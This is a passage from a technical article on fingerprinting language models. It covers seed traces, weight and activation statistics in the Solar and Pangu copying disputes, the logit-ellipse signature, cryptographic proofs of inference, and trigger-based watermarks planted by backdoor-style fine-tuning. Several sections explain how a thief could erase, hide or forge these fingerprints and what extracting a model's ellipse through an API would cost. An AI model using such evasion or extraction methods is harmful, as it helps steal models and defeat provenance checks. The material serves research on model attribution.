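Attention strengthens the effect. In an untrained model, it does little more than average over the preceding tokens, which tends to cancel the parts that differ between tokens and leave the part they share. In the simplified model that Li and colleagues analyse, averaging over T tokens raises the similarity from 1/π to T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The vectors converge less in real transformers, because each layer adds to the hidden vector instead of replacing it. In a 12-layer model, the average similarity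 between the final vectors of different random sequences was 0.46. It was 0.25 without the attention layers and practically zero with attention alone.

The final hidden vector leans in the same direction whatever the input. The model computes each token's logit by multiplying this vector by the token's output weights, so a token whose weights point in that direction starts with an advantage. In 100 untrained models, the token whose weights best matched that direction was the one the model favoured most 76% of the time.

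### The SeedPrint test

Training teaches a model which tokens to prefer, so Li and colleagues look for traces of the random starting weights one step earlier, in the final hidden vector. Their test, SeedPrint, feeds the same random vectors to two models and finds the coordinates of the final hidden vector whose average values rank among the highest in both. For each of these coordinates, it then measures whether the inputs that give high values in one model also do so in the other.

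SeedPrint uses Kendall's rank correlation, which considers the inputs in pairs. If both models give the higher value to the same input in 55% of pairs and disagree in the other 45%, the correlation is 0.10. SeedPrint compares all these correlations with those from two tables of random numbers and classifies the models as related if the p-value is below 0.01.

To isolate the effect of the seed, Li and colleagues trained four small models on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Each trained model matched its own untrained version, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6 × 10⁻⁴. When they compared each trained model with an untrained model from another seed, the lowest p-value was 0.035. The test was right every time, but the sample is small. The random tables also only approximate unrelated models, so the false-alarm rate is not exact.

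Next, they continued training one of the models on text unlike the web pages it had first been trained on, using simple children's stories for one version and computer code for another. For comparison, they gave a model from a different seed the same extra training. The table shows how similar each resulting model was to the original according to SeedPrint and four rival measures. Intrinsic Fingerprint compares statistics of the weights, and REEF compares the models' internal activity. One HuRef measure compares the weights directly, and the other compares products of weights.

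| Method | Stories: descendant | Stories: unrelated | Code: descendant | Code: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeedPrint (p-value, related below 0.01) | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.90 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 0.83 |
| Intrinsic Fingerprint (similarity) | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.489 | 0.445 |
| REEF (similarity) | 0.759 | 0.658 | 0.557 | 0.580 |
| HuRef, direct (similarity) | 0.999 | 0.332 | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| HuRef, products (similarity) | 0.996 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 0.026 |

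Li and colleagues count all four rival methods as failures on code, because each scored the true descendant too low for a match. Three of them still scored it higher than the unrelated model, so they might have identified it with a threshold set for this kind of change. The fourth, REEF, scored the unrelated model higher.

The original and its descendant share both their starting weights and the original's training on 10 billion tokens before the two diverged, so SeedPrint's tiny p-values in this experiment can't be attributed to the seed alone. The comparison with an untrained model isolates the starting weights, and it gave far weaker evidence.

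The same applies to the larger models in the study, which are public descendants of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. SeedPrint linked all of them to Llama 2. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna, which was trained on 370 million more tokens, but 0.002 for CodeLlama, which was trained on 500 billion more. That is still below the threshold, but only by a factor of five. Heavy training evidently weakens this fingerprint, and the p-value could exceed the threshold for a model trained on several trillion more tokens.

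### The seed's influence on generated text fades

Suzuki and colleagues used a classifier to tell three models apart by their writing. The models had different seeds, and a seed normally sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the classifier was picking up both effects. The researchers then varied one at a time. When only the starting weights differed, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 39.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counts words could tell the models apart almost as well when only the data order differed as when both did.

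They also extended training from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens and repeated the test at six points, starting at 10 billion tokens. The classifier's accuracy fell as training went on, both for models with different starting weights and for models with different data orders. As the models learned from the same text, their writing became more alike.

Fine-tuning gave another sign that this trace is weak evidence of ancestry, because the classifier distinguished close relatives about as well as unrelated models. It correctly attributed text 40.3% of the time for three copies of one model fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders, and 40.8% of the time for models with three different parents fine-tuned in the same order.

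These findings are compatible with the traces that DePue and Li and colleagues found, because training constrains a model's text, hidden activity and weights to different degrees. It directly pushes the model's predictions on ordinary text towards the training data, so models trained on the same data make similar predictions. SeedPrint's random vectors don't occur in training, so training doesn't force two models to respond to them alike. Individual weights are constrained even less, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. Two models can therefore write almost identically while each model's weights still correlate faintly with their own starting values.

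The studies also cover different amounts of training. SeedPrint's direct evidence that traces of the seed survive training comes from models trained on about 10 billion tokens. Suzuki and colleagues took their earliest measurement at the same point, when the starting weights still clearly influenced text. Only DePue's analysis, which examines the weights, shows traces of the starting weights in fully trained commercial models.

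### Whether removing the traces would cost any skill

Neither DePue nor Li and colleagues report trying to remove the traces from a finished model and measuring the loss of utility. The persistence of the traces doesn't show that the model depends on them. The 445 rows in DeepSeek-V4-Flash survived because training did not use them. An attacker could replace such rows with new random numbers, and the model would behave differently only if someone used one of the corresponding tokens.

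Erasing the faint correlation in the other weights may also do little damage to the model. An attacker who repeats DePue's search can find the seed, regenerate the starting values and subtract their contribution from each matrix. If the correlation is 0.005, this removes it and changes the weights by about 0.5% of their overall size, which is roughly the error caused by quantising them to 8 bits. Removing a stronger correlation would require a larger change, which might do some damage, and only an experiment could show how much.

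Hiding the traces takes less work. SeedPrint compares coordinates by number, so reordering the hidden vector without changing the model's function would disrupt the comparison. The same reordering would scramble the positions that DePue's search depends on. An examiner could partly work around this by sorting the values in each preserved row before comparing them.

Li and colleagues removed a different effect of initialisation. Averaging in the attention layers gives the first token of a text unusually large values before training begins, and trained models pay that token far more attention than its meaning justifies. When the researchers trained small models with a correction that evens out these values, the excess attention nearly disappeared. Perplexity fell from 21.33 to 21.02 on one dataset and rose from 30.36 to 30.48 on another. The excess attention is common among transformers, so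 it can't identify a particular model, and the researchers had to train new models to remove it. Still, the result shows that a feature can originate in the starting weights and last through training without being necessary for performance.

A developer could forge the traces with the same arithmetic that might erase them. They could copy another model's preserved rows into the unused rows of their own model, or add a small multiple of another model's starting values to their weights. DePue's search would then match their model to a seed they never used.

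## Weight and activation statistics that follow architecture or data instead of ancestry

Traces of the starting weights can identify a model because they don't depend on the task. Some other statistics can match even between models without a common ancestor, because training pushes networks with similar designs, or networks that learn from similar text, towards much the same values. Two public accusations of copying, one against the Korean company Upstage and one against Huawei, relied on statistics that may have this fault.

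### The Solar Open dispute

Upstage built Solar Open 100B for a government programme to develop Korean language models from scratch. In January 2026, KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko Suk-hyun, who heads another Korean company, Sionic AI, suspected Upstage of fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. Ko had compared the two models' gains, the learned factors in their normalisation steps, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8%.

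Gains start at 1 and usually stay positive, and two lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even if their patterns differ. Take the lists (0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8):

cosine = (0.8 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8) / (√4.08 × √4.08) = 4.00 / 4.08 ≈ 0.98

Both lists have a mean of 1. Subtracting the mean leaves (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0, −0.2), whose cosine similarity is 0. Cosine similarity calculated after subtracting the means is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places. In general, two unrelated lists whose standard deviation is s times their mean have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + s²). A standard deviation of 18% of the mean is enough to produce Ko's 96.8%.

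Upstage's head, Kim Sung-hoon, responded at a public session on 2 January. He showed training logs, intermediate checkpoints and a loss that started high and fell gradually. He compared Ko's argument to accusing one dictionary of copying another because both use the same alphabet.

Sionic AI then revised its position in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which reports an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the two models' gains but a Pearson correlation of 0.01. It also adds two comparisons to the original analysis. INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, scores 1.00 on both measures. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model, has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both Solar and GLM, so Ko's original reasoning would make Phi more likely than Solar to be a copy of GLM. Phi's Pearson correlation with each of them is only 0.02.

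The low correlation doesn't prove that Solar is independent, though. Someone who copied GLM and reordered its hidden vector would scramble the pattern of the gains without changing their mean, which would also give a high cosine and a correlation near zero. Sionic AI now says that the gains alone are not enough to settle the question, and the gains make up only about 0.0004% of Solar's weights. Upstage's training records are better evidence of independence, if they are genuine. The government planned to check the model again before its evaluation in mid-January.

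According to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the company deliberately kept Solar's arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 8 of 128 experts active for each token plus one that is always active. Solar differs from GLM in other ways, including its vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and its use of experts in every layer.

### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using one type of attention matrix, such as the query matrix. The method calculates the standard deviation of the matrix's entries in each layer, so a model with 48 layers has a profile of 48 numbers. It standardizes each model's profile to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then correlates the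 two. If the models differ in depth, it stretches the shorter profile by interpolation.

Pangu's profiles correlated with Qwen's at 0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward blocks of Pangu and Qwen also had similar profiles. Yoon and colleagues inferred that Huawei had upcycled Qwen and trained it further. To support this, they showed that a model Alibaba had openly upcycled kept a profile much like its parent's.

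Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation and stated that it had not built the model by further training another company's.

This method subtracts the mean, so it avoids the error in the Solar case. But neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so a profile of 48 layers contains much less information than 48 independent numbers. If the spread of the weights grows steadily from the first layer to the last in two unrelated models, their profiles will correlate strongly. The relevant control is a separately trained model with the same design and data. In the SeedPrint experiments, such a model scored 0.950 on this statistic, higher than Pangu's 0.927. However, those models were small, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method is less reliable on small models. There is also no public sign that Huawei and Alibaba trained on the same data.

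A different statistic also points to Qwen2.5-14B. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Pangu has a similarity of 0.91 with that model, 0.30 with the older Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 with Llama-2-13B. They assume that Pangu comes from Qwen and did not set out to test the accusation. But Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, which Meta trained separately, score 0.92 on the same scale. Together, the two statistics make descent from Qwen more plausible but don't establish it. The neuron-matching tests described earlier would provide stronger evidence, and they could be run because both models' weights are public.

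Whatever the truth about Pangu, a thief could multiply each layer's value weights by some factor and divide its output weights by the same factor, which would remove this fingerprint without making the model less useful. By choosing a different factor for each layer, the thief could give the value profile almost any shape, including that of an innocent developer's model.

### What REEF compares

Examiners can also compare the hidden vectors that two models produce for the same texts. Exact rewrites interfere less with this comparison, because they can reorder, rotate or rescale the vectors but leave the relations between vectors for different texts unchanged.

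REEF, the method of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, feeds 200 questions to both models and records the hidden vector at the last token of each question, usually in layer 18. For each model it builds a table with 200 rows and 200 columns, showing how similar the vectors are for every pair of questions. If X and Y hold the two models' vectors, with the average over the questions subtracted, the score is

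CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

The cosine similarity of the two tables is called centred kernel alignment. It can compare models whose hidden vectors have different lengths, because both tables are the same size.

In the original tests, relatives of Llama 2 averaged 0.96 similarity to it, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Llemma scored 0.996 despite heavy retraining. Two models with the Llama architecture but different training data scored low, so architecture alone was not enough for a match.

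Later tests found far less separation between related and unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 56 models from seven lineages and applied REEF to 672 unrelated pairs. The average score was 0.728, and every pair scored at least 0.5, the usual threshold for declaring models related.

Part of this comes from the formula. The diagonal of each table compares every question with itself, so its entries are always positive and inflate the cosine similarity much as the positive gains did. Suppose the vectors are pure noise, with n questions and d coordinates. The n diagonal entries are about d each, and the other entries, roughly n² of them, are about √d in size with random signs. Two unrelated tables then overlap by about nd², while the squared size of each is about nd² + n²d, so

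CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

With 200 questions and 8,192 coordinates, this is 0.976, the same value Tang and colleagues got in a simulation. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal gave 0.001.

Real activations are much less like noise, and the correction changes their scores less. In a smaller test with the base and chat versions of the seven models, the correction lowered the average score for unrelated pairs from 0.718 to 0.646. Related pairs averaged 0.801, but the two groups overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own chat version.

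To find the source of the remaining similarity, the team replaced all the weights of the seven base models with random numbers. The corrected score, averaged over all layers, was 0.46 for the random models and 0.69 for the trained ones. So the questions and the architecture account for much of the similarity, and training adds to it, even though these models have no common ancestor.

The original REEF results look better largely because they used Llama 2 as the reference model. When *Spectral Signatures* repeated the comparison with Llama 2, six unrelated models again scored only 0.13 to 0.18. Unrelated models score higher against other reference models.

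REEF still provides some information about ancestry. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 22 models, using lists of candidate parents that included close relatives of the true parent. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21. But it can also indicate descent when models have only been trained similarly, as it did in the SeedPrint experiment with computer code.

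### FNF and TrFP

Two newer methods try to separate ancestry from this general resemblance. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from brain imaging. They run a model on ten Wikipedia passages and use independent component analysis to find 64 groups of coordinates that tend to be active together. They then track each group's average activity from token to token and correlate it with that of each group in another model. The score is the highest average correlation among all 4,096 pairings of groups, so even unrelated models score well above zero.

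The table gives some of their results. Scores above 0.5 count as a match.

| Pair | Relationship | CKA | FNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat and CodeLlama-7B | same parent | 0.883 | 0.918 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | parent and enlarged descendant | 0.323 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | same developer, successive generations | 0.796 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | same developer, different sizes | 0.799 | 0.537 |
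| Llama-2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | same design, different data | 0.416 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | different developers | 0.857 | 0.256 |

FNF separates developers much better than CKA does, and the OpenLLaMA result shows that it doesn't simply follow architecture. Liu and colleagues count the Qwen models as successes because they belong to one family, but a developer can train models of different sizes from separate random initializations on much the same data. The Qwen scores are practically the same as that of Solar-10.7B, an earlier Upstage model that contains Mistral's weights, so at that score FNF can't distinguish a descendant from a separately trained model with a similar recipe.

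TrFP, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, ignores which way the hidden vector points. For every question and layer, it records how much the layer changes the vector relative to its length,

ρ = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖

so a layer that adds a change of length 2 to a vector of length 10 gets a ρ of 0.2. It also records how ρ differs from the previous layer's value and how far the vector has moved from its starting point. TrFP then subtracts the average over all questions, which removes the baseline that the questions share, and compares what remains.

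On the set of 56 models, TrFP made no errors at a threshold of 0.5. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs scored 0.248. The unrelated pairs included Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-14B, which were probably trained on similar data, so the result is some evidence that TrFP follows ancestry more closely than FNF does. A stricter test would compare models of the same size that differ only in their seed, as SeedPrint did for REEF.

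### Attempts to change the activations

The REEF and TrFP teams both tried to remove a model's fingerprint through further training. REEF reports that fine-tuning a model to make its activations differ from the original's left it unusable. It concludes that a model's abilities come from its representations, so a thief cannot escape detection this way. But the unrelated models in the same paper work well with similarity scores of around 0.2, so this kind of fine-tuning may have caused the failure.

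In the test of TrFP, the attacker fine-tuned two models for 1,000 steps to lower the fingerprint score while keeping language performance. The attacker knew the method but not the owner's questions, and used 200 questions from another dataset instead. Similarity quickly fell towards −1 on the attacker's questions but never dropped below 0.5 on the owner's, and stronger attempts to lower it mostly damaged the model. The protection therefore came largely from keeping the owner's questions secret. An attacker who trained on a broad mixture of texts might do better, since the change would be more likely to carry over to unseen questions.

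### Whether one statistic can identify a model and predict its performance

If a fingerprint also measured how well a network has learned, removing it should make the network somewhat less capable. *Spectral Signatures* comes closest to testing this, because it uses the same statistic to identify a model's family and to predict its benchmark scores.

The statistic describes how unevenly a weight matrix stretches its inputs. For a matrix W, the researchers take the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. They keep the larger half and compare each of these k values with the largest one left out, λ₀:

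α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

If the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the larger half is 4 and 8, and α = 1 + 2 / (ln 2 + ln 4) ≈ 1.96. Replacing the 8 with 80 lowers α to about 1.46. A low α means a few directions dominate the matrix. Before training, α is high and nearly uniform across layers. Training lowers α and makes it vary across layers in a pattern, which in the paper's example settled after about 16,000 steps.

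To compare two models, the researchers rank each model's layers by α for each of seven matrix types, then average the rank correlations between the two models. The method identified the correct base model, out of eight candidates, for 126 of 128 descendant models (98.44%). Most of the confusion was between two versions of Mistral 7B.

This task was easier than deciding whether two models are related at all, because one of the eight answers was always correct. Llama-7B scored 0.92 against Llama 2, higher than the 0.80 to 0.87 that a merged model scored against its three real parents. The same paper also reports a rerun of GhostSpec, the singular-value method with a threshold of 0.85. Three models that do not descend from Llama 2 scored between 0.89 and 0.94 against it, so those invariants can also reflect a shared design or recipe.

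For the performance test, the researchers collected 499 models with 19 million to 70 billion parameters. They predicted a model's benchmark scores by averaging those of the three models with the most similar signatures, counting closer ones more. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the models' scores ranged from 23 to about 71, and the average error was 1.95 points. Errors on three other benchmarks were between 2.27 and 3.25 points.

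The statistic both identifies a model's family and predicts its scores, but the predictions may depend on the family resemblance. The three nearest neighbours of a fine-tuned Llama 2 are likely to be other fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, which have similar skills because they share a parent. A perfect record of family relationships might predict their scores about as well. A fair test would compare the method with a predictor that uses only each model's family, or would use families new to the method. The paper instead compares it with two methods that summarise models' activations.

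The researchers also tested rankings within families, using fine-tuned models that had gained more than 5 points over their base. Across two families and four benchmarks, the predicted ranking agreed significantly with the real one in seven of eight cases. The exception was MMLU for Llama-2-13B (p = 0.83). This suggests that the signature reflects something about skill beyond the base model's identity. But families also have branches. In the paper's comparison of Llama 2 descendants, CodeLlama and its relatives form a separate cluster, so the nearest neighbours may again be close relatives.

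The paper's robustness tests are stronger evidence that the signature can be separated from skill. When the researchers added random noise as large as the weights to Llama 2, its similarity to the original was still about 0.98. Such noise would almost certainly leave a language model unable to produce coherent text. Deleting 30% of the weights, a much milder change, lowered the similarity further, to 0.89.

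The signature can also change while the model keeps all its capabilities. The researchers prove that rescaling a whole matrix or reordering its rows doesn't affect α. Stretching some directions more than others does change α, and the exact rewrites of value and output matrices can do this, so they can alter both sets of α values.

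## The geometric signature in a language model's outputs

A fingerprint in a model's outputs by definition survives any function-preserving rewrite of the weights, even one that changes many of the weights' statistics. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe such a fingerprint, which occurs naturally in nearly all widely used language models. It is a geometric pattern in the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens, and the scores for a single token position are enough to recognise the model.

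### From a sphere to an ellipse

A transformer normalises its d-dimensional hidden vector one last time just before producing logits. This keeps the vector's direction but gives every vector practically the same length. Finlayson and colleagues choose units in which this length is 1, so the normalised vector x̂ lies on a sphere of radius 1 for every prompt.

The model next multiplies each coordinate by its gain γ and, in some designs, adds a fixed bias β. Finally it multiplies the result by the output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

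logits = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. These steps can stretch, rotate and shift the sphere, which turns it into a high-dimensional ellipse. All the logits the model can produce lie on that ellipse.

The ellipse takes up very little of the available space. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens but a hidden vector of only 8,192 coordinates, so its logits stay within an 8,192-dimensional subspace of a 128,256-dimensional space. The ellipse confines them further, to part of that subspace. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), by the same three researchers, had already used the subspace to identify models.

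An examiner who works through an interface receives log-probabilities, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities, instead of logits. The two differ by the same amount for every token, so subtracting each set's own mean gives the same numbers. These centred logits also lie on an ellipse.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the hidden vector has two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. The normalised vector lies on a circle, x̂₁² + x̂₂² = 1. With all gains equal to 1 and no bias, the output matrix might give these logits:

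l₁ = 2x̂₁,  l₂ = x̂₂,  l₃ = −2x̂₁ − x̂₂

They always add up to zero, so they lie in a plane and are already centred. Substituting them into the equation of the circle gives an ellipse in that plane:

(l₁/2)² + l₂² = 1

For x̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the logits are (1.2, 0.8, −2.0) and the probabilities are 58.4%, 39.2% and 2.4%. The examiner sees the log-probabilities (−0.537, −0.937, −3.737) and subtracts their mean of −1.737 to recover the logits. The examiner then divides the first logit by 2 to reverse the stretch. The result is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so the output is on the ellipse.

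Another model might produce the logits (1.2, 0.9, −2.1), which rank the tokens in the same order and give them similar probabilities. But reversing the stretch gives (0.6, 0.9), which has length 1.08, so this output can't have come from the first model.

With only three tokens, the centred logits of any model lie in this plane, so only the ellipse distinguishes one model from another. In a real model, the subspace already excludes nearly all other outputs.

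### Tests on released models

Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs from four openly released models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They measured how far each output was from each model's ellipse, using the same check as in the example. To make the test harder, they first moved each output into the subspace of the model they were comparing it with, keeping the probabilities of shared tokens as close as possible to the originals. A test of the subspace alone would have accepted all these outputs. The ellipse test identified the right model every time, and each output was several orders of magnitude closer to that model's ellipse than to any other.

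The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it. The two versions differ by so little training that their skills should be almost identical, yet each has its own ellipse. The signature therefore identifies a particular version of a model, and models derived from that version may not share it.

Some of a model's descendants keep its ellipse, because the ellipse depends only on the final weights W, γ and β. Many fine-tuning methods that use little compute don't change these weights, so the ellipse stays exactly the same however much the rest of the model changes. If someone replaced the weights in every earlier layer with random numbers, the model would write gibberish, but all its outputs would still lie on the ellipse.

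### Why a tiny change erases the signature

A thief who has the weights can easily move the model off its ellipse. In the three-token example, suppose the thief changes the 2 in the output matrix to 2.02. The same hidden vector now gives the logits (1.212, 0.8, −2.012). The first token's probability rises from 58.4% to 58.8%, and the ranking stays the same. But when the examiner reverses the original stretch, the length is 1.0036 instead of 1, which is a clear mismatch if the calculation is accurate to six digits.

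No ordinary benchmark would detect the change. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points. A small shift in the logits also changes an answer only when two tokens were almost tied. The surface of an ellipse has no thickness, so an exact test only has to tolerate rounding and other small numerical effects.

The function a model computes determines its ellipse, so two models with identical outputs must share it. Skill depends much less on the exact function, because a great many functions earn practically the same benchmark scores. A thief wants the skill and has no reason to preserve every output to the sixth digit. Under the definition of separability used for other fingerprints, this signature is therefore separable with almost no loss of skill, even though no rewrite that preserves the function can remove it. Finlayson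 and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the outputs or parameters erase the signature.

The examiner could accept outputs that only come close to the ellipse, since unrelated models are much further away. The thief would then have to make a larger change, but Finlayson and colleagues did not measure how large, or how much utility the model would lose.

A thief who offers the model through an interface can hide the signature even more easily by returning only text, because the signature is in the log-probabilities. When the paper appeared in October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered log-probabilities, and only for a few models. A host can also return log-probabilities for fewer than d tokens, which lets an examiner rule a model out but not confirm a match.

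Some common settings leave the signature readable. Developers usually don't quantise the output matrix, so running the rest of the model at lower precision shouldn't affect the ellipse. Hosts often divide all the logits by a number called the temperature to make the choice of words more or less random. At a constant temperature of 2, every output in the three-token example would have length 0.5, and the examiner would recognise the same ellipse at half its size. A thief could hide the signature better by adding a tiny random number to each log-probability, which moves the outputs off both the ellipse and the subspace.

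### Why forging it takes more work

Almost any change to an output moves it off the ellipse, but forging an output that lies on the ellipse requires knowing where the ellipse is. Anyone with the weights can calculate this from W, γ and β, so the signature is hard to forge only while these stay secret. Without the weights, a forger has to reconstruct the ellipse from the model's outputs, using a method that Finlayson and colleagues adapted from work by Carlini and colleagues.

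The forger first finds the subspace, which takes only about d outputs, by stacking them into a matrix and counting the independent directions they span. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how clear this count can be in a toy model with a hidden size of 64, where the singular values of the outputs fall by fourteen orders of magnitude at exactly 64. The forger can then move any other model's outputs into the subspace, as Finlayson and colleagues did in a test.

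Finding the ellipse itself requires many more outputs. Within the subspace, its equation has the form

Σ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ + Σ Pᵢxᵢ = 1

where the first sum counts each pair of coordinates once. The x values come from an observed output, and the unknowns are the numbers Q and P. There are d(d + 3)/2 of them, and each output supplies one linear equation. The three-token example has five unknowns, so five outputs in general position are enough. Llama 3 8B, with a hidden size of 4,096, needs about 8.4 million.

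Solving the equations gives the stretches, the bias and the orientation of the ellipse. It can't show how the hidden vector was rotated before the stretch, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. Some function-preserving rewrites use this freedom in the rotation.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated what it would cost to collect enough outputs at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost |
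|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 (estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo |

Doubling the hidden size quadruples the number of outputs needed but raises the cost at least eightfold. The cost grows faster because the interface reveals only a few log-probabilities per query, so each output from a larger model takes more queries.

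The forger then has to fit the ellipse. The computing time for this grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed a fitting program on 64 processors for up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to a typical model with 70 billion weights. They estimated that the fit would take thousands of years, though they caution that this is only a rough guide.

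They recovered the ellipse of a language model with one million weights and a hidden size of 64. The estimated stretches were slightly too small because real models add a small constant during normalisation to avoid dividing by zero, which puts their vectors just inside the sphere. This effect shrinks in larger models, but in some small ones it made an earlier fitting method return a surface that wasn't an ellipse.

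Large models may be less safe than the estimate of thousands of years suggests. Solving 33.6 million linear equations by ordinary elimination takes about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, so the forger would need less than 1% of that arithmetic. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the table of equations would fill about 9 petabytes. Rounding errors in the outputs could also spoil the solution. Finlayson and colleagues found that solving the equations for sufficiently large models took too much memory for graphics chips, and that approximate methods lost too much accuracy.

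A large enough budget might still overcome these obstacles. The difficulty is only polynomial, growing as a fixed power of the hidden size, whereas cryptographic schemes are designed so that the difficulty quickly outgrows any realistic budget. Finlayson and colleagues also can't rule out a shortcut that produces new points on the ellipse without fitting it first.

They propose using the ellipse as a secret key. A provider would give it to a third party, who could settle a dispute over whether the provider's model had produced a harmful reply. The third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone who knows the ellipse can also forge outputs that lie on it.

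Another weakness of the scheme is that the test checks each token position separately. A forger could save genuine outputs and rearrange them so that their top-ranked tokens form a reply the model never gave, and every part would still pass. To catch this, the verifier could search a record of everything the model has produced, or use a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from the log-probabilities and check whether the parts are consistent with each other.

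### A cryptographic proof of which weights replied

Cryptography can provide a much stronger link between a reply and a model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. One purpose, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), is to expose a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

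The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one exact set of weights. For each request, the provider then computes a proof that the committed model produced the output tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so unlike the verifier of an ellipse, the person checking it doesn't need to hold a secret.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment, which is needed only once per model, took about 39 minutes. One Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens per second, and checking a request of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which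 AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Proving a reply still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it, whereas the ellipse signature adds no GPU time to running a model. The prototype's security also depends on its software. Anthropic proved the key guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but does not promise that the running code matches those proofs exactly.

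FlashProve makes it very hard to lie about which weights produced a reply, but it doesn't help an owner trace a stolen copy. The model works just as well without the proofs, so a thief can leave them out. A thief could also reorder the stolen neurons, publish a commitment to the new arrangement and give valid proofs that every reply came from it. The owner could still identify that copy by its ellipse if the thief returned the log-probabilities.

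## Marks planted by extra training

The fingerprints described so far are unintentional, but an owner can also plant one deliberately by training the model to give a prearranged answer to a secret trigger. Unlike the ellipse, which shapes every output, this answer appears only when someone enters the trigger. Planting or removing the mark therefore need not disturb ordinary use, though a thief would have to find a way to remove it.

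### Training a model to answer a trigger

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, planted triggers in image classifiers. They collected 100 abstract pictures and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". During training they added two of these pictures to every batch of 100 photographs, and the network learned the random labels along with the real ones.

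On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, an unmarked network gave the random label for 7% of the pictures, while the marked network gave it for all of them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.42% without the mark and 93.81% with it. On the much larger ImageNet collection, accuracy was 66.64% without the mark and 66.51% with it.

When the researchers reset the output layer and retrained the whole network, marks learned from the start of training largely survived, but marks added to a finished network faded sharply. This matters for language models because the schemes below all add their marks to a finished model.

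### Thousands of triggers in a language model

In a language model, the trigger is a piece of text and the answer is a word or phrase. The owner fine-tunes the model to lower the loss −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to trigger x. The owner needs many trigger-answer pairs, because testing a suspect model reveals the triggers to whoever runs it, who can then block them.

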